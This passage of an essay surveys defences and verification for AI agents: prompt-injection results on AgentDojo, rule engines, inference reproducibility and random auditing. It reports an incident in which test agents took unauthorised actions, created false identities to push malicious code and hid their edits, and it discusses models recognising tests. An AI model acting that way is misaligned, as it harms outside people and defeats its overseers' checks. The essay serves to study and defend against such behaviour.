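| CaMeL, rules off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, rules on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Even with the rules off, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that would never appear in the plan. For instance, an instruction to send money is unlikely to succeed against an agent that only summarises recent payments. Switching on the rules stopped the remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of tasks completed.

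These figures probably understate how much the rules help. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, whereas an adaptive attacker would look for plans that CaMeL's two-model design doesn't protect. In one task, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file asked for, which let the attacker choose the agent's actions when the rules were off. Even a perfect record on the 47 harder combinations shows only that an agent resists at least about 92% of such attacks, according to calculations by Garby and colleagues.

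Randori always enforces its rules, but lets the planning model make exceptions. Before reading anything untrusted, that model can mark a particular item, such as the amount on a bill, as acceptable for a payment. Removing these exceptions reduced the number of tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 from 31 to 26.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks untrusted and secret data. They proved that their own interpreter has no such gaps, and checked the proof by computer. The theorem is a form of noninterference. It guarantees that changing secret data can't change what an observer without access to it sees, and that untrusted data can't affect decisions that require trusted data. The proof doesn't cover data that the planner has marked as acceptable.

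Both successful attacks on Randori used such an exception. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own request, so the agent carried it out by doing what the user had asked. To stop this attack without refusing every such request, the agent would have to notice that the bill looked suspicious, which requires a judgment about meaning that labels can't provide. CaMeL's designers consider this kind of attack outside their system's scope.

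Limits also take computing time and users' attention. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), agents that click through screens processed 1.88 times as much text with a CaMeL-style defence as without one. The defence still could not stop every attacker who controlled part of what the agent saw. CaMeL's users have to write and maintain rules. Its designers acknowledge that frequent requests for approval may wear users down, and someone who has approved many harmless emails will probably not read the next one carefully.

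Some researchers try to reduce this burden by having software write the rules. *DRIFT* (2025) describes a system that creates new limits for each task and updates them as the agent works. This saves users effort, but they can no longer read all the rules in advance. *DRIFT* reports tests of the system on AgentDojo and acknowledges that the benchmark covers only a limited range of tasks and attacks.

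### Google's two layers

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) recommends combining fixed rules with defences that use AI models. The first layer is a policy engine, a deterministic program that checks each action before the agent can carry it out. In the paper's example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm any between $100 and $500. It might also stop an agent from emailing outsiders after reading suspicious material, unless the user agrees.

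Such rules are easy to test but take little account of context. A rule that stops an agent from reading a document and emailing its contents to an attacker may also stop it from reading the same document and emailing a summary that its user wants. Díaz and colleagues also warn that it is hard to write rules for every action an agent could take.

Díaz and colleagues' second layer of defence uses models because they can recognise threats that the rule-writers didn't think of. Developers can train the main model to ignore injected instructions, use a smaller model to look for signs of attack, or have a model estimate whether a plan will end badly. But Díaz and colleagues accept that these defences can't give guarantees, and that nobody can predict exactly how the defences will fail.

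A fixed rule can limit the loss from attacks that a detection model misses. Suppose the model misses one attack in 20, and a rule limits an agent's spending to $500 a day. The model reduces the average loss from an attack to at most $25. An attacker who keeps trying will eventually get past it, but he still can't take more than $500 in a day. Without the rule, he could empty the account the first time he succeeded.

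Google has continued to develop this approach. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes an example Google published in August 2026, in which a model does the reasoning and the surrounding system enforces strict limits.

### When permitted actions add up to harm

A rule about single purchases doesn't limit an agent's total spending. An attacker who knows that the agent asks for confirmation at $100 can have it buy 50 gift cards at $99 each, or $4,950 in total, without the user seeing a request. Making the threshold unpredictable would hardly slow him down. If it varied randomly between $80 and $120 with each purchase, he could keep each one at $79. A daily limit on total spending works much better, even if the attacker knows the limit.

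Other combinations are harder to assess. An agent might have permission to search the web, open accounts, send messages and propose changes to public software. A programmer does all of these in an ordinary week, but together they are also enough to commit fraud. Whoever writes the rules has to recognise the dangerous combination in advance, and there are far too many combinations to check them all, as with the unmanned boats' manoeuvres.

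In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure how well agents can break into systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it tested seven models in a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These numbers aren't a reliable guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used.

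In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of harm outside the tests.

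No agent escaped, or tried to escape, from the virtual machines that separated the agents from AISI's other systems. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports that the agents stayed inside them. This limit worked, but it didn't prevent the harm, because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. To measure the models' full ability, AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. No one had told the agents not to deceive people outside the test.

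AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It did not anticipate deception on this scale, which is consistent with Yampolskiy's argument about unfamiliar strategies. But it didn't need to foresee the false identities to prevent them. If the network had allowed agents to download from a short list of sites and send nothing else out, they probably could not have contacted the maintainer. Such a limit would also make the test less like a real attack. AISI now plans to control network access more closely while keeping as much realism as it can.

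Some of the tasks were misconfigured, so agents wrongly believed they could not succeed within the rules. But agents also went beyond their task in some runs where they had all the information they needed. AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agents thought they were still in a fictional exercise. A limit on outgoing traffic would work whatever the agents believed, whereas an instruction to leave real people alone depends on the agent knowing which people are real.

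AISI found out only because its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. It will also design future tests assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its task.

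### Limits that exist only on paper

Anthropic has since examined four incidents in which its own models reached the open internet during hacking tests, all built by a single outside partner. According to Anthropic, the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic searched for further cases and found none as serious. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

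AISI knew that its agents could reach the internet but misjudged what they would do there. Anthropic's partner had chosen a limit that would have prevented the harm, but it was not in force. Anyone relying on the description of the test would have confidently but wrongly predicted that nothing could leave it. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine before running any model on it might have revealed the mistake in a few seconds.

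## What a verifier needs: repeatable behaviour and unpredictable tests

Someone has to check descriptions of systems because they can be wrong, as happened with the hacking tests that Anthropic's partner had left connected to the internet. A verifier is a person or organisation that checks another party's claim about a system. For example, a customer might want to check which AI model is really answering her. Checking is easiest if the system does exactly the same thing when the verifier runs it again. But if the other party knows which parts the verifier will check, it can cheat on the rest.

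*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, lists unpredictability as one of the difficulties of verifying military AI. It draws too sharp a contrast between machine-learning models and deterministic software, which it treats as exhaustively testable. A trained model can also be deterministic, and nobody can test an ordinary program on every input, since ten typed letters alone allow 141 trillion possibilities. But if a model is deterministic, a verifier who finds a failure can at least reproduce it.

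### Rebuilding a program bit for bit

Experts may have read a program's source code, but most users download a compiled file and have to trust that it came from that source. In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had added malicious code to SolarWinds' network-management program while the company's computers were compiling it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the company's updates containing that code.

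Reproducible Builds, a project supported by many free-software developers, aims to let outsiders detect such changes. According to the project's *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the program bit for bit. The environment matters because a newer compiler may turn the same source into different machine code. Developers also have to remove accidental differences, such as a recorded compilation date. Several people can then compile the program independently and compare hashes of the results. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it will almost certainly change if any bit of the file does.

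A match shows only that the program came from the published source. Anyone who recompiled Debian's faulty version of OpenSSL would have reproduced the fault exactly.

Reproducible builds conflict with the practice of giving each user a randomly varied copy of a program. Suppose 10,000 people use a program and 100 of them recompile it to check their copies. If everyone is supposed to have the same file, the other 9,900 can compare their hashes with the hash the 100 confirmed. If every copy is different, those users can't tell by comparing hashes whether a copy differs because of malicious code or harmless variation. An attacker who alters one randomly chosen copy then has a 99% chance of picking a user who doesn't recompile.

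Developers can reduce the conflict by having the compiler take all its random choices from a seed and giving each user the seed for her copy. She can then rebuild her copy exactly, but she can't rely on other users' checks because their copies differ, and an attacker who steals the seed learns her layout. A simpler option is to give everyone the same file and randomise the program's position in memory when it starts, as operating systems already do. This randomises less of the program, but users can check the file before running it and still get some protection when it runs.

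*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) proposes extending reproducible builds to AI models. Nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so an outsider would have to repeat the training and check whether the result was the same model. This would require the code, the data, the random numbers and details of the hardware. Few outsiders could afford to retrain a large model, and developers often can't legally share the data.

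### Why a language model changes its answer

Even an outsider who has the finished model may be unable to reproduce its answers. For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model scores the possibilities and the software draws one at random, favouring high scores. Users can set the temperature setting to zero so that the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The same prompt should then always produce the same answer, but the answer often varies.

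In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab investigated this for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so the best guess at the next answer would have been right less than 8% of the time, a min-entropy of about 3.7 bits. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

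The differences begin with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last few. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this small difference can change which one scores higher, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

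The order of addition changes because a server handles requests from many users together, in batches, and the software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. Many engineers instead blamed the parallel processors in a graphics chip, which may finish their work in a different order each time, but Thinking Machines Lab got identical results when it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip. An operator who knew every request could predict the answer exactly, but a user can't because she doesn't know how many other people are using the server.

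The researchers fixed this with software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the software was slower. Producing 1,000 short answers from a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

Widely used server programs now offer deterministic modes, but these don't always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two such programs by varying the batch size, splitting long prompts into different pieces, and reusing or recalculating stored results. Most of the deterministic settings gave identical scores throughout with one model, but every setting failed some comparisons of every kind with another. The researchers built their own server program, Vosti, which passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and they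 proved by computer that its scheduling and storage can't affect the scores. Vosti produces text faster than one of the existing deterministic modes but slower than the standard modes. The proof doesn't show that the answers are right, since a deterministic server can give the same wrong answer every time.

An operator may not need to slow its server down to give a verifier repeatable results. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that results from ordinary server software can be reproduced exactly if the verifier knows the model, hardware, software versions and batch size. Recording the batch size adds one number per step of the calculation. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so the verifier doesn't need the same chips. A few calculations gave results that depended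 on which processor finished first, and recording the batch size and other settings would not make those repeatable.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) avoids the rounding problem by using whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. Karim's company split a model with 107 billion parameters across three machines and got exactly the same output as on one. The method isn't faster than standard software, and Karim leaves a guarantee against a dishonest server to future work.

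### Checking which model a provider ran

Many companies run open models for paying customers, who can't see what happens on the server. A company can save money by quantising a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits, without telling customers. Honest companies also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

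Karvonen and colleagues' check works even when the random draw is switched on. Most server software makes the draw by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the highest total. If the provider and the verifier start from the same seed, they add the same random numbers. Suppose two tokens score 5.0 and 4.6, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 5.3 and 5.5, so both parties should choose the second token. A rounding difference of 0.01 won't change that choice. Honest parties will disagree only when the two highest totals are almost equal.

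In the experiments, more than 98% of the provider's tokens matched the verifier's. The verifier measures how far each of the provider's tokens fell short of the one she would have chosen, and averages the shortfall over many tokens. With about 300 tokens, she could almost always tell a model with four-bit weights from the original with 16-bit weights. Detecting subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. Without a shared seed, a verifier can check only whether the text looks statistically normal, and a provider could defeat one such check by adjusting the temperature.

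Researchers disagree about how closely results must match to satisfy the verifier. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a commercial system that settles disputes by running the model again, argues that every bit must match, because otherwise the parties could argue about what counts as close enough. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) lets customers rerun parts of a calculation and accepts small numerical differences, which makes the method easier to use on varied hardware. But a dishonest provider can exploit any differences the verifier ignores. Cankaya warns that the provider could use them to hide messages or unreported work.

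Developers have already used approximate checks on a real project. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model with text generated on computers around the world. Each computer submitted a compressed record of its calculation, and a trusted machine repeated the calculation to confirm that the contributor had used the right model. Because longer texts take more computation to produce, the developers also checked that contributors had not stopped early.

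All these checks require the verifier, or someone she trusts, to have the model's weights. A company that keeps its weights secret could supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the model correctly. But Karvonen and colleagues estimate from published figures that proving a single 2,000-token answer from a medium-sized model could take 18 days, so proving every answer is impractical. Rerunning every answer is also impractical because it would roughly double the work, so the verifier has to choose a few to check.

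Which requests a verifier checks matters as much as how accurately she checks them. Customers can already check open models by sending requests at temperature zero, which need no shared seed. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could run the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

### Checking a multiplication with a random vector

Running a language model is mostly matrix multiplication. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check a matrix product. Suppose someone claims that A times B is C. The verifier tosses a coin to set each entry of a vector r to 0 or 1. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is right, the two answers always agree.

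For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a cheat submits (20, 21) and (43, 50). The verifier can choose from four vectors.

| Random vector r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Does she notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (20, 43) | Yes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (21, 50) | Yes |
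| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | No |

She catches him half the time. Freivalds proved that this is the worst case for any wrong product. Let D be the difference AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that isn't zero, say in row i and column j. She misses the error in that row only if

dᵢ₁r₁ + dᵢ₂r₂ + … + dᵢₙrₙ = 0.

At most one of the two values of rⱼ can make this sum zero, whatever the other coin tosses were, so she misses the error with probability at most 1/2. After 20 independent rounds, the probability that she has missed it every time is at most 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

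Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the usual method takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers. Each round of the check takes about three million, so 20 rounds take about 6% as many as multiplying the matrices again.

The guarantee disappears if the cheat knows the vectors in advance. A verifier who always uses (1, 1) would accept the false product in the example, because the cheat added 1 to one entry and took 1 from its neighbour. Even 20 known vectors wouldn't protect the larger product, since he can adjust 1,000 entries in each row and has to preserve only 20 sums. But the verifier only has to keep her vector secret until she has the claimed answer. She can then publish it, because he can no longer change the answer to suit it.

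### Questions that a prover cannot foresee

Computer scientists have worked out how much a verifier gains in general from being unpredictable. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who has very little, by answering her questions.

If the verifier is deterministic, the prover can work out every question she will ask. He could write down the whole conversation in advance and give it to her to read, so asking questions gains her nothing over a written proof. She can therefore check only problems in the class NP, in which every correct "yes" has a reasonably short proof that is quick to check. For example, it may be very hard to tell whether a large sudoku has a solution, but anyone can quickly check a completed grid.

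Now suppose the verifier may toss coins. A colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man holds the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and has less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. If the man swapped them according to a list that the friend had seen, the friend could answer correctly even if both balls were red.

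In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that a verifier who tosses coins can check the answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE by questioning a prover. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take longer than the age of the universe. One such problem is whether the player to move in the board game Hex can force a win from a given position, on a board of any size. A written proof might have to cover an astronomical number of replies by the opponent, but a prover could convince the verifier in a fairly short conversation.

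Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, though nearly all computer scientists expect it to be. If it is, the random verifier can check far more than a predictable verifier with the same computing power, though she has to accept a tiny chance of error.

### Challenges that the prover computes

Questions drawn at random convince the person who asked them, but someone who reads the conversation later can't be sure that the prover didn't know the questions beforehand. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed having the prover compute each question himself by hashing everything he has said so far. If he changes an answer, the next question changes unpredictably. Anyone can recompute the questions later, so thousands of people can check one proof without contacting the prover. Many blockchains, which are shared public records of transactions, rely on such proofs.

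This makes the test repeatable, but it also gives the prover more attempts. In a live conversation, a one-in-a-million chance of cheating successfully is very small. But a prover who computes his own questions can privately try a million openings and publish only the one that works. Designers therefore aim for a chance of around one in 2¹²⁸.

In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published an attack that doesn't depend on many attempts. It targets a well-known type of proof that a program produced a certain output. They constructed a program that computes the same hash function as the proof system, so it can compute the verifier's question in advance. The prover can then give an accepted proof of a false output. They also showed how to rewrite any program so that it does exactly the same job but allows such a proof.

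The attack works without breaking the hash function, but the cheat must choose or rewrite the program. Theorists had known for years that specially constructed proof systems could fail this way, but this system was close to those that companies use. A verifier who drew her questions at random after receiving the prover's answers would not have had this problem, because no program could have computed the questions beforehand.

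### The cars that passed in the laboratory

Car regulators had a similar problem with an emissions test that was completely public. To compare emissions fairly, they had every car follow the same sequence of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen gave its diesel cars software that recognised the sequence and turned the pollution controls fully on for the test, but turned them down on the road.

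The cars passed their official tests for years. Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from cars driven on ordinary roads, and reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015 and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The laboratory test measured emissions accurately and gave the same result every time, but the car's software could detect when it was being tested. The US Environmental Protection Agency responded by adding other tests and said it would not tell manufacturers what they were. From 2017 the European Union required new models to pass a test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. Traffic, hills and weather make each drive different, so software cannot recognise the road test by a fixed sequence of speeds.

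### How many items to check

An inspector who can't check everything can still learn a lot from a random sample. If a share p of the items is bad and she checks k of them, chosen independently and at random, her chance of finding at least one bad item is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 1% of items are bad and the verifier checks 300 at random, her chance of finding at least one bad item is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The table shows how many checks she needs for the same chance when the share of bad items is different.

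| Share of items that are bad | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These numbers don't depend on the total number of items, provided there are many more than she checks. Cankaya calculates that a verifier who reran 3,200 randomly chosen answers a day would have a 96% chance of catching a provider who misreported one in 1,000, even if the provider produced trillions of tokens. She might need about 30 ordinary processors to do this, including the extra work of imitating a graphics chip's rounding. If the provider knew which answers she would choose, her chance of catching it would fall to zero.

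Random checks are much less useful against someone who needs to cheat only once. If a treaty banned a certain kind of AI training, and one of 10,000 computing jobs broke it, 300 random checks would have a 3% chance of finding that job. Random checks suit cases where cheating is worthwhile only if it is frequent, as when a provider saves a fraction of a penny on each answer.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses unpredictable tests to check companies that keep their models secret. An auditor sends requests that look like ordinary customers' requests, and asks the company for cryptographic proofs of how it produced the answers only after receiving them. Even if the analysis caught only 1% of dishonest answers, and the company cheated on 10% of requests, about 3,000 audited requests would give a 95% chance of catching it. Because the company has to prove so few answers, the method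 slows its service by about 1%. The guarantee assumes that the company can't tell the auditor's requests from anyone else's.

A verifier can avoid this assumption if the other party has to commit to its work before she chooses what to check. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider publishes a hash of the full record of a calculation. The verifier then picks a few random paths through the record, and the provider has to reveal the entries along them. It can't alter those entries without changing the hash.

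*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher et al., 2026) uses the same approach to verify that a scientist trained a model as claimed. Two honest training runs that start from different random values end with different weights, so the verifier can't test the claim by retraining the model and comparing weights. But she can rerun a short segment of the scientist's run and see whether it produces the weights he recorded. The scientist publishes a hash of his records at the end of each pass through the data, and a random number generated only afterwards determines which segments she reruns. If he invented a fifth of the segments, 14 checks have at least a 95% chance of exposing him.

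Nguyen and colleagues also looked for statistical oddities in the training records. This detected some kinds of tampering, but invented runs that copied genuine statistics looked no stranger than honest ones, and only the random checks caught them. The experiments used models with at most 500,000 parameters, far smaller than today's language models. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in announcing a fixed number of checks a few at a time. A scientist who knew there would be 14 checks would know after the 14th that no more were coming.

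### AI models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to recognise the test. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, since its training data includes many descriptions of them. Developers, including Anthropic in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, have reported that their 2026 models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

A model that recognises a test might behave just as well in real use, or it might be more careful in the test, as drivers are when they see a police car. Either way, the tester can no longer assume that the results describe ordinary behaviour. Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. In 1,000 tests, the tester should expect about two failures instead of 20, so she would report a failure rate of about 0.2%.

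Choosing tests at random hides which test comes next, but the model may still recognise each one as a test if the whole collection looks artificial. More realistic tests help, though they cost more and can put real people at risk, as AISI found when it gave agents open internet access.

Testers can also sample the model's real work after it is finished, as an auditor samples a company's invoices. The model can't predict during a task whether a person will later review it, because nobody has chosen the sample yet. This works only if the reviewers can recognise harm, and it comes too late for harm that can't be undone, so a fixed limit on what the model can do is safer in those cases.

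Yudkowsky's fourth claim was that alignment work should not be done against an adversary at all. Testers can hide a test from an AI model without treating it as an adversary, just as an auditor can sample invoices at random without accusing the company of fraud. The auditor's sample will turn up honest mistakes too. Unpredictable tests are worth having even if the model has no aims of its own, since a model that has merely learned to behave differently in tests will give misleading results.

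The evidence also partly supports Yudkowsky. If a test works only while the model fails to recognise it, and models get better at recognising tests, testers will have to keep making their tests harder to recognise, even though the model may become more perceptive than they are. They probably can't do this forever. Hidden tests can help developers find out whether a model behaves the same way when nobody is checking, but developers still have to build a model that does.

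### What surprise costs

Unpredictable tests can be unfair. If two companies cheat equally often and the inspector visits only one, only one pays the fine. The companies may also suspect that she didn't choose at random. She can reassure them by publishing the hash of a secret number before they submit their work. Each company then submits its own number with its work, she reveals hers, and all the numbers together determine what she checks. Neither side can control the choice, because she can't change her number without changing its hash, and the companies submit theirs before seeing hers. Anyone can repeat the calculation afterwards.

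Unpredictable tests also make results harder to compare. Suppose two AI models would each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and a tester gives each its own random set of 100. Their scores will differ by more than 11 points about one time in 20. Giving both models the same secret questions removes the part of the difference that comes from one set being harder. But developers may learn the questions once they have been used, so the tester has to keep writing new ones. The European Union had a similar problem with road tests for cars, because a cold day or a steep road can raise emissions. It initially let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, which also made the test easier to pass.

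Finally, developers need to know what standard they have to meet. If an inspector fails a model without saying what it did wrong, the developer can't fix it. If the inspector invents the standard on the day, the developer can meet it only by luck. Driving examiners avoid this by publishing the skills a learner must show and keeping only the route secret. Learners who can drive don't need to know the route in advance, though those who have practised only one route may fail.
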